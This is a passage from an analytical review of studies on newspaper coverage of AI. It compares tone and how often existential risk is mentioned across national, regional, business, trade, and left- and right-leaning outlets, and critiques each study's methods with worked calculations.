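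The sample contains no business titles, so the index can't show whether they differ from quality papers. The main division is between national and regional papers. After ChatGPT's release, the average score fell by 7% for the national papers and rose by 61% for the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo attribute high anxiety to newsrooms that suddenly had to cover a subject they didn't know well. The papers for which they report the growth in coverage give this explanation mixed support:

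| Newspaper | Reach | Headlines after ChatGPT, as a multiple of those before | Change in anxiety index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Münchner Merkur | Regional | 37.6 | +19% |
| Manchester Evening News | Regional | 27.0 | +16% |
| San Francisco Chronicle | Regional | 10.7 | +50% |
| New York Times | National | 10.7 | Fell |
| Guardian | National | 4.9 | −6% |
| Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung | National | 2.3 | −20% |
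| La Voz de Galicia | Regional | 2.0 | +59% |

Coverage grew equally fast at the San Francisco Chronicle and the New York Times, but anxiety rose at the Chronicle and fell at the Times. La Voz de Galicia had the smallest growth in coverage in the table but the largest rise in anxiety. Sanguinetti and Palomo attribute that rise to the paper's very low starting score.

The 61% rise for regional papers is also larger than the rise at any of the four regional papers in the table. A change in the mix of papers probably explains part of it. La Voz de Galicia had the lowest scores and published 79 headlines before ChatGPT and about 156 after it. Judging by the growth rates, that was roughly three-quarters of all the regional headlines in the first period but only a third in the second. If the regional figure is an average over headlines, it would have risen even if every paper had kept exactly the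 same style. (Ouest France, the fifth regional paper, published too few headlines to make much difference.)

La Voz de Galicia scored low because it wrote about local people and institutions and things that were already happening. The Guardian ran more opinion pieces by well-known writers, more questions and more headlines that addressed the reader directly. Its website also gets about ten times as many monthly visits, and its worldwide readership gives it less reason to run local stories, such as one about a Galician hospital.

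Tone and anxiety did not change together in this sample. Across all ten papers, positive headlines became 26% less common after ChatGPT's release and negative ones 59% more common, although positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones. But the anxiety index rose by only 11% overall and fell at four of the five national papers. Using the index to measure negative tone, or a count of negative words to measure this kind of anxiety, could therefore easily mislead.

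### Less hype, more drama

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in three quality papers, the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports their finding that journalists at all three papers were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT but often wrote about tension and uncertainty over where AI was heading.

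The recurring frame, which Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability", is that AI will change everything whether we like it or not, but nobody knows how. This leaves room for catastrophe, but much less for preventing one by stopping development, because the frame presents the technology as inevitable. A newspaper could therefore take extinction seriously and still treat the pause letter as unrealistic.

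The "drama" in Magalhães and Smit's title is a struggle for power among governments, companies, experts and citizens, in which journalists also take part. In all three papers, writers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. Magalhães and Smit treat these comparisons as a sign of existential fear, but some writers may have mentioned nuclear weapons for other reasons, such as to make a point about arms races or international inspections.

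Magalhães faults the papers despite the absence of simple hype. He argues that journalists served the interests of the big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. Like Nielsen, he thinks journalists accept too much of what the industry tells them, but his concern is the assumption that nobody can refuse AI, whereas Nielsen's is inflated claims about what it can do.

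The three papers come from different countries and have similar kinds of readers. They all use the same frame, which suggests that it isn't peculiar to the American press. But the comparison includes no tabloid or business paper, so it's unclear whether the frame is typical of quality papers or of newspapers generally. The shared frame also doesn't show how often any of the papers mentioned extinction.

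### Business titles

*Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Press* (Vergeer, 2020) examined all the newspapers in the Netherlands from 2000 to 2018. Different types of newspaper favoured different AI topics. Religious papers published less about AI than others, even though some AI topics, such as machine consciousness, touch on religious questions. Positive and negative sentiment stayed in balance over the years, but this was across the whole press, so business papers could still have been mostly positive and others mostly negative.

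*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) allows a closer comparison for the Wall Street Journal. It analyses 208 articles about AI from the Journal, the New York Times and the Washington Post, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students recorded whether each article gave more weight to AI's benefits or its drawbacks. The students agreed closely in tests on part of the sample.

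| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly costs | Neither | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| New York Times | 60 | 43% | 18% | 38% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 15% | 58% |

The Journal published more than twice as many articles stressing AI's benefits as articles stressing its costs, while the Post and the Times published more articles stressing costs. The Journal also ran the most articles about AI and wrote more about economic benefits than the other two papers. The Post covered regulation and ethics more than the Times did, and the Times wrote the most about technical shortcomings.

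The most common "cost" of AI in this study, found in 53% of the articles, was that it didn't work well enough, which is the reverse of a catastrophic risk. The Times, for example, looked back on IBM's Watson system as a lesson in technological hubris. Such an article counts as critical of AI, but the criticism is that the machines are weaker than their makers promised. Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and terms such as "superintelligence" rarely appeared except in criticism of hype. The Post published the most statements about extreme harm, but they were a very small part of its coverage.

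In 2021–22, the Journal therefore differed from the other two papers mostly on whether AI was useful, fair and well regulated. None of the three reported much on extinction, so the gap isn't evidence that the Journal reported less on it. All the articles were published before ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement.

The Journal is a business paper, and Vicsek and colleagues also classify it as further to the right than the other two. They note that its tone fits other research in which left-leaning outlets were more critical of AI. Because the other two are left-leaning general papers, the sample can't separate the effect of politics from that of a business readership. Including a left-leaning business daily or a right-leaning general paper would have helped.

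#### Forbes before and after ChatGPT

Evidence on Forbes mainly concerns its volume of coverage. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, gathered 5,846 articles published within six months before or after ChatGPT's release by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The sample excludes papers such as the New York Times because they are not free, and it contains no specialist technology titles like Wired.

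Forbes ran more AI coverage than any other site before ChatGPT, and its output still grew more than sixfold afterwards. BuzzFeed's output roughly tripled. Only about 1% of Fox News's articles came from the first six months. People magazine and the Daily Mirror published far less about AI than Forbes did.

Forbes's early start fits the idea that business readers wanted news of AI before the general public did. But Forbes may publish more articles on everything, and the counts aren't shares of its total output. The sample also came from Google searches, and Ryazanov and colleagues mention signs that Google favours recent results, which could exaggerate the growth at every site.

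With so few Fox articles from before ChatGPT, there is almost no baseline for measuring a later change at the outlet, which makes it hard to tell whether left and right moved apart. In a comparison that starts in 2022, the arrival of AI coverage at a right-leaning outlet could easily look like a change in its opinion of AI. Ryazanov and colleagues report on danger and risk only for all 18 sites combined, so their results don't show whether Forbes was calmer than Fox or the BBC.

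### Technology and trade titles

Nguyen and Hekman's *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (2022) covers 3,098 articles from four mainstream and technology-related outlets in the United States and Britain over 11 years, according to Ryazanov and colleagues. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage in the sample as a whole became more critical over time, but this finding doesn't show how technology titles differed from newspapers.

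They also found that a small group of reporters wrote a large part of the coverage. One of them, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the articles, or at least one in sixteen. When so few people write about AI, a difference between two outlets may reflect the habits of one or two journalists, and could disappear if one of them changed jobs.

The German study *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) separates technology titles from newspapers. It analysed 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 in national, regional and specialist media. About a fifth of the articles came from six specialist titles, and two-thirds of those articles came from the technology site Heise. The other specialist titles included the computer magazines Chip and Computerbild.

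The team used topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together and people then name each group. The team sorted the resulting 25 topics into six broad perspectives, including economy, politics, and ethics and society. The topic on the future of AI, which included utopias and dystopias, came under ethics and society.

Kieslich and colleagues compared specialist, national and regional titles, and were surprised to find that the specialist titles had the strongest economic perspective. The specialist titles mainly presented new products and explained how AI works but, unlike the regional press, they also covered research and ethical approaches to AI. National outlets had the most varied coverage, while regional papers wrote more and more about local universities and research centres. When the pandemic began, the specialist titles kept writing about AI at a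 steady rate, whereas AI coverage in regional papers fell to between a fifth and a third of its peak.

This finding covers the articles' topics but not their tone, and an article about a new product can still be harsh. The specialist titles in the sample include magazines for people choosing a computer or phone. Their interest in products may be weak evidence about a title for software engineers, and weaker evidence about American sites that report on AI companies every day.

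#### Danish trade media in 2025

More recent figures from Denmark do measure tone. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) coded 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and judged whether the headline and subheading together presented AI positively, neutrally or negatively.

| | Trade media | National news media |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54% | 38% |
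| Negative | 11% | 34% |
| Mainly about strategy and market position | 39% | 23% |
| Mainly about regulation | 6% | 18% |

Positive articles outnumbered negative ones by about five to one in the trade media but only slightly in the national media. Most of the difference comes from the share of negative articles, which was three times as high in the national media.

The two groups also chose different subjects, as the table shows, and tone varied widely by subject. Of the articles about efficiency and financial results, 72% were positive, as were 60% of those about strategy, while articles on regulation were more often negative. Trade media could therefore look more favourable than national papers because they ran more stories about strategy and fewer about regulation, even if both treated each subject the same way. Figures for the tone of each subject within each kind of outlet would show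 how much of the gap remains after accounting for subject.

Some negative headlines weren't hostile to AI. Vestergaard and colleagues cite one about how much the construction industry was losing by missing out on robots. Articles about companies that used little or no AI were 78% negative, and at least some of these blamed the companies for falling behind, which is good publicity for AI.

The coding also depended a good deal on judgement. In a first trial with five grades of tone, all three coders agreed on only a quarter of the articles. They agreed more often in a second trial with three grades, but that trial used the same ten articles, which they had already discussed. Inconsistent coding alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 11% against 34%, but the exact figures are less reliable than they look.

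The study's "trade media" category includes papers about farming and cars as well as engineering and computing. The study counts the business daily Børsen, where Vestergaard works, as a national news outlet. It is therefore better evidence about titles for particular industries than about the business press or technology journalism. It also covers only AI in Danish companies, a topic in which the danger of human extinction rarely comes up.

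### Readers and access

The American and Danish studies each found a milder tone in a title with specialist readers. One explanation is that such readers want to use AI or invest in it, and so care less about its harm to society. Another is that reporters at these titles depend on companies for interviews, early access to products and advance news of their plans, and so avoid offending them.

Some direct evidence about readers comes from another team in the same programme, which spoke to small and medium-sized companies about AI before the Danish study. According to Vestergaard and colleagues, several of the companies wanted more practical coverage that didn't just call AI a threat or a revolution. An editor who met this demand would print fewer warnings, even without pressure from an AI company.

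Specialist readers may also want scepticism, however, because investors have a strong interest in knowing when a company is exaggerating. Vicsek and colleagues found no more hype in the Journal than in the other two papers, and some Journal articles criticised hype, including one headlined "Tech giants pour billions into AI, but hype doesn't always match reality". A business paper might apply the same doubt to a prediction of extinction, particularly one from a company with a product to sell.

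The evidence on access is indirect. Kieslich and colleagues cite research showing that technology and science journalists rely heavily on press releases and often see their job as telling people about new products. According to a summary of the research overview *AI hype in journalism*, earlier reporting on automation mostly quoted government officials and administrators, but journalists turned to technology executives once "AI" became the usual label.

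Vicsek and colleagues measured how the choice of sources relates to tone. They counted anyone helping to develop or sell a product, whether at a company or a university, as invested in it.

| People quoted in the article | Articles | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

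The differences are much larger than those between the newspapers, but they don't prove that access makes reporters less critical. A journalist reporting on a new medical tool will naturally call its inventor, and one investigating a biased police system will call its critics. The subject of an article may therefore determine both its sources and its tone.

The newspapers also wrote differently when they used the same kinds of source. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38% of those in the New York Times still emphasised costs, against 7% in the Wall Street Journal. Vicsek and colleagues read these critical articles closely and found that the journalists had added their own negative opinions. Times reporters did this most and Journal reporters least. The percentages come from small numbers of articles, but they suggest that reporters with access to a company can still cover it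 critically.

A rough calculation also suggests that sources aren't the whole explanation for the Journal's milder tone. Suppose that the paper made no difference and that every article had the average chance of emphasising costs for its type of source. To arrive at the Journal's 27%, the paper would have needed about 47 of the 52 articles that quoted only invested people, and none of the 41 that quoted no invested people:

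0.47 × 21% + 0.53 × 32% ≈ 27%

Such a lopsided division is hard to believe, especially since the Times also published several articles that quoted only people with a stake in AI. The Journal's choice of subjects, its politics or its writers' habits must account for some of the difference.

Dependence on company sources should soften coverage when those sources want to talk about benefits, but it could make coverage of catastrophic risk more alarming if reporters simply pass on what the sources say. By 2023, some of the most prominent people warning of extinction were running AI companies. Samples from before ChatGPT, or about AI in ordinary Danish firms, contain few such warnings, so a title that seems mild in them could still have reported extinction prominently when Altman or Hassabis raised it.

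## Tone in left- and right-leaning US outlets, 2018 to 2024

Vicsek and colleagues compared only three newspapers, so they couldn't tell whether the Wall Street Journal was more favorable to AI because of its business readers or its politics. Two larger studies group outlets by their AllSides ratings and score thousands of articles with the same software. The first found that left-leaning outlets wrote more negatively about AI in the two years to May 2021. The second covers American outlets from 2018 to 2024, which allows a direct test of whether left- and right-leaning outlets diverged in tone.

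### A gap before ChatGPT

*Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2023) analysed 7,840 articles. They came from the news database Factiva, according to *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2023), published on the psychology news site PsyPost. Each article was in English, mentioned "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", and appeared in an outlet that AllSides had rated. The articles dated from 25 May 2019 to 25 May 2021, a year either side of a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd.

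The liberal-leaning outlets included the New York Times, the Washington Post, CNN and the Guardian. The conservative-leaning ones included the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and the Daily Mail. The search word "algorithm" is broad enough to include a story about how Instagram chooses which posts to show.

Yi and her co-authors measured tone with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words from fixed lists. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) gives the calculation:

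tone = % of positive emotion words − % of negative emotion words, rescaled to run from 0 to 100

A 500-word article with 15 positive words and 10 negative ones would score 1 (3% − 2%) before rescaling. The program doesn't check whether emotional words refer to AI.

Liberal-leaning outlets had a more negative tone than conservative-leaning ones, even after Yi and her co-authors controlled for publication date and two other LIWC scores, which measure how analytical and how authentic a text sounds.

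The paper's abstract and the accounts by Virginia Tech and Dolan give the direction of the gap but not its size. The size matters because, in a sample this large, even very small differences can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. If each side supplied half the articles, a gap of only 0.05 standard deviations would have been significant, though no reader would notice it. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one article's score and the average.

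*Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that right-leaning outlets had more negative headlines on average across all subjects from 2000 to 2019. Left-leaning outlets are more negative about AI. Since they don't seem to be more negative in general, the difference probably has something to do with AI or the stories in which it appears.

The partisan gap may still have less to do with politics than the labels suggest. The conservative-leaning outlets named above are a business daily and two popular papers, while the liberal-leaning ones are all national general news outlets. The type of outlet can also affect tone, and *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) found that US national outlets were more cautious about generative AI than local and specialised ones. Counting the Journal as conservative is also questionable, since AllSides now rates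 its news Center. If the Journal supplied a large share of the conservative group's articles, the partisan gap could partly reflect the difference Vicsek and colleagues found between the Journal and general newspapers.

### Concern about bias

Yi and her co-authors attribute the gap to worry that AI magnifies social biases, such as those based on race, gender and income. They base this on a mediation analysis, which tests whether one difference between two groups can account for another.

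Here is an invented example. Liberal-leaning articles score 10 points lower for tone than conservative-leaning ones. Concern about bias appears in 40% of the liberal-leaning articles and 10% of the conservative-leaning ones. Within each group, articles that raise the concern score 20 points lower than those that don't.

part of the gap that runs through bias = (40% − 10%) × 20 = 6 points

The other 4 points remain between articles that treat bias the same way. In the real data, Yi and colleagues found that concern about social bias accounted for part of the gap, while concerns about privacy and unemployment did not.

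A mediation analysis can't prove that concern about bias caused the negative tone. An editor who already dislikes AI might commission more stories about biased software, in which case the dislike came first. Left-leaning outlets might also report more on courts and policing, where the news is grim and questions of bias come up often. In addition, a report on discrimination is likely to contain negative words that describe the discrimination, and software that scores tone from word lists would count them against AI even if the writer thought the technology could help.

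Comparing tone before and after Floyd's death avoids one of these problems. Newspapers' opinions of AI didn't cause his death, so any causal link must run from his death to the tone of coverage. Defense One's *AI has a political problem* quotes the paper's statement that the event affected sentiment towards AI in both liberal and conservative media. Tone became more negative afterwards, as Yi and her co-authors expected. But the second year of their sample also included most of the pandemic's first year and a presidential election, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the protests.

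The sample ended eighteen months before ChatGPT came out. The negativity the study explains is about discrimination by software already in use, and people who worry about that may not fear extinction at all. An outlet full of columns like Stephen Marche's in the Guardian, which dismissed talk of extinction, would look strongly averse to AI in such a study.

### Did the two sides move apart?

In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) tested directly for divergence in tone. This is a master's thesis in psychology at the University of Vienna, so it may not have had the outside review a journal article gets. But Paluch published his hypotheses and methods before running the main analysis, and put his data online.

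He collected 14,752 articles containing the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", published by 14 American outlets from January 2018 to December 2024. He combined AllSides's Left and Lean Left ratings, and likewise its Right and Lean Right ratings, which gave 4,094 articles from the left, 3,518 from the centre and 7,140 from the right. The thesis doesn't name the outlets, so readers can't tell whether the right-leaning group is mostly business titles, tabloids or political sites.

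Paluch used the same labels for all seven years. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025) criticises ratings like AllSides's for giving each publisher a single fixed position. But fixed labels help in a test of divergence, because no outlet changes group halfway through.

He also left out opinion pieces, which makes the articles easier to compare but removes the pages where an outlet's politics are usually most obvious. His results would not show a split over AI between left-wing and right-wing columnists, even if it had grown wide.

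#### Three measures

The first measure is the Tone score from a newer version of LIWC than the one Yi and her co-authors used. LIWC's documentation describes the score as a percentile from 1 to 99. A higher score means more positive language.

The other two measures concern language about the future and use a separate word list with four categories: positive foresight, negative foresight, anticipation and fear. Paluch calculated the percentage of each article's words in each category, then converted the percentages to a common scale (*z*), where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

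foresight index = z(positive foresight) − z(negative foresight)

anticipation index = z(anticipation) − z(fear)

An article can score low on tone and high on foresight, for example if the writer complains about AI's current faults but predicts that AI will cure diseases.

Paluch planned to analyse both the foresight and anticipation indices but reports results only for foresight. The anticipation results would have been useful for studying coverage of catastrophic AI risk, because that index is the only one of the three measures with a separate category for fear.

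#### The seven-year trends

To estimate the trends, Paluch fitted a straight line to each political group's scores over time, while allowing each outlet its own usual level. Paluch tested for divergence using the interaction between time and political leaning, which is the difference between two groups' slopes. If left and right had moved apart steadily, their slopes would differ.

Across all outlets, tone fell by 0.031 SD a year, or about 0.2 SD over the whole period. The foresight index rose by 0.026 SD a year. Coverage therefore became slightly more negative in its language while its references to the future became slightly more hopeful. The differences between the groups' trends, converted here from daily to yearly figures, were:

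| Comparison | Tone, SD per year | p | Foresight, SD per year | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left minus right | −0.008 | .43 | −0.006 | .61 |
| Left minus centre | −0.002 | .87 | −0.069 | < .001 |
| Right minus centre | +0.006 | .63 | −0.063 | < .001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the real trends were identical. For tone, all three differences are well within what chance would produce. The thesis reports p = .950 for the combined test of the three groups, but the test statistic printed beside it, 0.69, corresponds to about .71, and neither value is close to significance. For foresight, the centre became more hopeful than both the left and the right, which showed no clear difference from each other.

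Paluch found no evidence that left- and right-leaning outlets diverged in tone, but this doesn't show that they stayed together. He estimates that tone fell about 0.05 SD further in left-leaning outlets than in right-leaning ones over the seven years. The 95% confidence interval, calculated here from his p-value, runs from tone falling 0.08 SD further on the right to 0.18 SD further on the left. The data therefore can't rule out a divergence nearly as large as the whole decline in tone across the sample.

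The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the model gives each outlet its own usual level but not its own trend. If one big centrist outlet became much more hopeful about AI, the change could appear in the model as a trend across the whole centre. This could easily happen with only 14 outlets in three groups, which is a reason for caution about the foresight result in particular.

A straight line is also an imprecise way to look for a change after 2023. If left and right moved in parallel for five years and then separated steadily during 2023 and 2024, lines fitted to articles spread evenly over time would show only about 70% of the final gap. If the gap instead widened steadily through 2023 and closed again through 2024, the lines would show about 60% of its peak. The two cases would look much the same, so the slopes alone are not enough to tell a lasting split from a brief one. Comparing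 the groups year by year would be more informative, and the data for it are public.

Carroll argues that CNN and Fox News each changed their tone on AI policy according to which party held the White House. The period Paluch studied covers three years of Donald Trump's presidency and nearly all of Joe Biden's. If other outlets did the same, the gap between left and right might have changed direction in 2021, and a single straight trend line through both presidencies would partly average out that change. Carroll's evidence is a few hand-picked headlines, so this is only a possibility.

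The overall fall in tone may not be specific to AI either. In the study of headlines on all subjects, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets both became more negative between 2000 and 2019, and their yearly averages were closely correlated (0.82). Paluch suggests that journalists paid more attention to regulation and social risk as AI became more important. That is plausible, but he didn't compare AI articles with articles on other subjects, so his figures can't rule out the possibility that news in general became more negative.

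#### The month after each release

Paluch also examined the 30 days before and after three OpenAI releases: the language models GPT-1 (11 June 2018) and GPT-3 (28 May 2020), and ChatGPT (30 November 2022). He tested whether the daily trend in tone changed, not whether articles were more negative afterwards. Before GPT-3, for example, tone was rising by 0.015 SD a day. Afterwards it fell by 0.028 SD a day, a change in trend of about −0.044 SD a day (figures are rounded).

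| Release | All outlets | Left | Centre | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | −0.020 | −0.033 | −0.258* | −0.012* | −0.021 |
| GPT-3 | −0.044* | −0.042* | +0.027 | −0.046* | +0.004 |
| ChatGPT | −0.015 | +0.018* | +0.010* | −0.034* | +0.052* |

(Changes in the daily trend in tone, in SD per day. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.)

GPT-3 was the only release with a significant effect across all outlets, but the model may have had little to do with it. It was released three days after George Floyd's death, a coincidence Paluch doesn't discuss. Paluch notes that GPT-3 at first circulated mainly among specialists, whereas the protests dominated the general news for weeks. Tone worsened by almost the same amount on the left and the right, as one would expect from Yi and her co-authors' account of the same weeks.

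After ChatGPT's release, the trend in tone improved at left-leaning outlets and worsened at right-leaning ones. The two trends differed by 0.052 SD a day (reported 95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.071). Paluch writes in the thesis's discussion section that right-leaning outlets showed no significant change, but reports a clear fall in the results section. If left-leaning outlets were already more negative about AI, as they were in the earlier study, these changes would have brought the two sides closer together. Paluch doesn't report how far apart they were to begin with.

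This result is less solid than its confidence interval suggests. A difference of 0.052 SD a day adds up to about 1.6 SD in a month, seven times the fall in tone over all seven years. The long-run comparison shows no change that large, so the change was either very brief or partly an artefact. The figure for centrist outlets after GPT-1 is even stranger, because it would put tone nearly 8 SD below the level projected from the earlier trend by the end of the month, although Paluch had removed every article more than 3 SD from the average.

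The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, are also suspiciously small. An estimate from part of a sample should usually be less certain than one from all of it, but for ChatGPT the standard error is 0.014 for all outlets together and only 0.005 to 0.007 for each political group. If the standard errors were larger for smaller numbers of articles, as is normal, the difference between left and right would have a standard error of roughly 0.033 instead of the reported 0.010 and would no longer be significant. This assumes that each group had its usual share of the articles during those two months.

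Even if the result is right, it is weak evidence of how either side treated warnings of catastrophe. The window it covers ended on 30 December 2022, three months before the pause letter and five before the extinction statement, and journalists that month were mostly trying out a new chatbot. On the foresight index, none of the releases produced a difference between the groups that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

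### A political split in South Korea

*Does the Media's Partisanship Influence News Coverage on Artificial Intelligence Issues?* (Chang, 2024) compared AI coverage in two South Korean newspapers, the conservative Chosun Ilbo and the progressive Hankyoreh. According to *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), Chang collected 684 articles published between 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2023 and kept the 584 that were substantially about AI.

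Two trained coders read each article and looked for one of two frames. A "development" frame emphasises economic growth, technical progress and a better quality of life. A "crisis" frame emphasises ethical problems, risks and harm. The Chosun Ilbo mostly used the development frame, while the Hankyoreh was more likely to use the crisis frame and to call for regulation.

The study used human coders, who can tell whether an article is criticising AI or merely describing something unpleasant, so it avoids the main weakness of word counts. It found a gap in the same direction as the American one, even though its sample starts after ChatGPT's release. But each side is represented by one newspaper, so the contrast may partly reflect the habits of two newsrooms. The British headlines from January to May 2023 also showed no strong political split, so left-wing papers are not necessarily gloomier about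 AI everywhere.

Chang's "crisis" category mostly covered everyday problems. Dolan lists fake news, privacy, job losses and growing dependence on AI among the Hankyoreh's themes, but not human extinction. An article on the extinction statement would presumably have counted as crisis coverage too, so the two papers could have differed on extinction in either direction without changing the overall result. Chang also pooled the seven months, so her study can't show whether the papers diverged over that period.

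### Why tone says little about extinction

Neither American study analyzed articles about extinction separately, so neither measured the tone of that coverage. A difference in average tone is still reasonable evidence that one group's readers see more unpleasant language around AI.

Random errors in the software's word coding should largely cancel out across thousands of articles. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of "mad", which can express anger, joy or mental instability, and argues that the other words in a text usually make up for such mistakes. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, were less confident after checking its coding of online posts by hand. In some categories, only about half of the words the program picked out belonged there, and it missed more than half of those that did. However, they examined posts by just eight people, and news articles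 are generally longer and more uniform.

Averaging over many articles doesn't remove scoring errors that depend on an article's subject. A story about AI helping doctors fight a painful disease may score as negative, and so may a column that mocks "doomsday" predictions, because it uses some of the same words as a warning. If left-leaning outlets ran warnings about extinction and right-leaning outlets ran columns ridiculing those warnings, the two groups could have the same average tone score.

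Extinction coverage is also likely to have only a small effect on average tone. Suppose that articles about extinction score a full SD lower than other AI articles, and that over the seven years they grew from 2% to 6% of left-leaning coverage but stayed at 2% on the right. That growth alone would lower the left-leaning average by only 0.04 SD.

change in the gap in average tone = (6% − 2%) × 1 SD = 0.04 SD

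Paluch found that tone in left- and right-leaning outlets didn't diverge over seven years, but the margin of error on that comparison is about 0.13 SD either way. The test could have missed a tripling of the left's share of extinction stories, because it would reliably detect a change only if that share grew by well over 13 percentage points more than the right's. His finding is therefore compatible with a large divergence in how often the two sides reported extinction. His data also stop in December 2024, before much of the argument over AI danger in conservative media.

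## How often left and right outlets reported existential risk, 2022 to 2024

Counting the articles that mention extinction is a more direct test than measuring average tone. Allaham and colleagues came close to doing this in two 2025 papers, both based on online news from January 2022 to October 2024.

In their preprint on 27 countries, 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI mentioned an existential risk. The share was higher in right-biased outlets (9.1%) than in left-biased ones (6.8%), even though left-leaning outlets had the more negative tone about AI in the American data from 2019 to 2021.

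Allaham and colleagues published the other paper in October 2025, in the proceedings of a conference on AI and ethics. The paper covers six countries and compares US outlets by political leaning in more detail. Its categories don't separate extinction from other failures of AI systems, so it is better evidence of how left and right outlets described the danger than of how often they mentioned it.

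### From links to categories

The links in the six-country paper came from GDELT, a database that monitors online news around the world. The team searched it for 40 terms, taking 31 from the most common relevant phrases in New York Times articles about AI and nine from reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems failed or did harm. The terms include "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "facial recognition", "deepfake" and "self-driving car". An article about a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian therefore counts as a report of harm from AI. Such articles rarely mention extinction, so they lower its share of the coverage.

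| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Links from GDELT | 921,057 |
| Links to sites on a list of established news sources | 178,172 |
| Articles whose text the team could download | 31,252 |
| Articles in which GPT-4o found an effect of AI | 20,935 |
| Articles in which GPT-4o found a harm | 12,385 |
| Articles reporting a harm, US sites only | 7,983 |

The list of news sources came from Media Cloud, a research project that tracks online news. The list excluded press-release services and sites that only collect other publishers' stories. It also determined which partisan sites could appear, so a right-wing site missing from the list could not enter the sample.

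GPT-4o then classified each article by whether it described an effect of AI, good or bad. Team members had found an effect in 77% of the 300 articles they labelled by hand, but GPT-4o found one in only 67% of the full set. At the human rate, about 24,000 articles would have passed this stage, some 3,100 more than did. If the model mostly dropped articles that touch on AI briefly, the study could undercount articles that mention existential risk, because most of the British articles in Horváthová's sample mentioned it only in passing.

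GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence summary of each harm in the remaining articles, producing 36,793 sentences, about three per article. The team checked the summaries for 50 articles and found problems in two. GPT-4o then put each sentence into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks.

The method measures how many articles mention a risk, not how much space they give it. If a feature about chatbots mentioned job losses, scams and the chance that AI escapes human control, GPT-4o would write three sentences and put them in three categories, and the article would count once in each. It would count as much towards the category containing loss of control as an article entirely about loss of control.

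### Is 9.1% really more than 6.8%?

The gap in the 27-country preprint is 2.3 percentage points, and whether chance could explain it depends on how many articles each group contains. In the US part of the six-country paper, 5.8% of articles came from outlets rated Right and 12.25% from outlets rated Left. If the same proportions held in the preprint, it would have about 946 right-biased articles and 1,998 left-biased ones.

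standard error of the gap = √(0.091 × 0.909 ÷ 946 + 0.068 × 0.932 ÷ 1,998) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2.3 points about 3.5% of the time, so the gap would just pass the usual 5% significance test. Right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk in about 86 articles, compared with the 64 expected at the left's rate.

The calculation treats every article as independent, which understates the uncertainty. One site may have a columnist who writes about extinction every month, and another may have an editor who thinks the risk is nonsense. If allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.5 points, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. One or two busy writers could account for the difference of 22 articles.

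#### Harm stories as the total

Both figures are shares of articles that report a harm, so they don't show how prominent existential risk was in each side's coverage of AI as a whole. In the six-country sample, about 40% of the articles that the team downloaded reported a harm. Suppose that the figure was 40% for right-biased outlets but 55% for left-biased ones, which is plausible if the left was more critical of AI generally:

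right: 9.1% × 40% = 3.6% of all AI articles

left: 6.8% × 55% = 3.7% of all AI articles

The right's lead would disappear. More generally, the order reverses if left-biased outlets report harm at more than about 1.34 times the right's rate.

The right had the higher share but appears to have published fewer articles on the subject. Applying the preprint's rates to the US sample gives about 42 articles from outlets rated Right and 67 from outlets rated Left. If the much larger Left-Center group matched the Left's rate, it would add about 290. An American who read free news sites at random in these years would probably have come across the idea of extinction far more often on a left-leaning site than on a right-leaning one.

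#### Countries as an alternative explanation

A gap between left and right in a sample from 27 countries could also come from differences between the countries. Here is an invented case with only two of them. Existential risk appears in 10% of British harm stories and 6% of American ones, whatever the outlet's politics. If British articles make up 78% of the right-biased group but only 20% of the left-biased group, the shares are:

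right: 0.78 × 10% + 0.22 × 6% = 9.1%

left: 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 6% = 6.8%

Together, these two countries produce the preprint's figures, even though left and right outlets don't differ at all within either one. Real countries probably don't differ so neatly, but Allaham and colleagues did find differences between them. For example, the share of harm stories that mentioned a failure of AI safety ranged from 14.4% in Australia to 21.4% in Israel. Comparing left and right outlets within each country would remove this problem.

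#### What the model counted as existential

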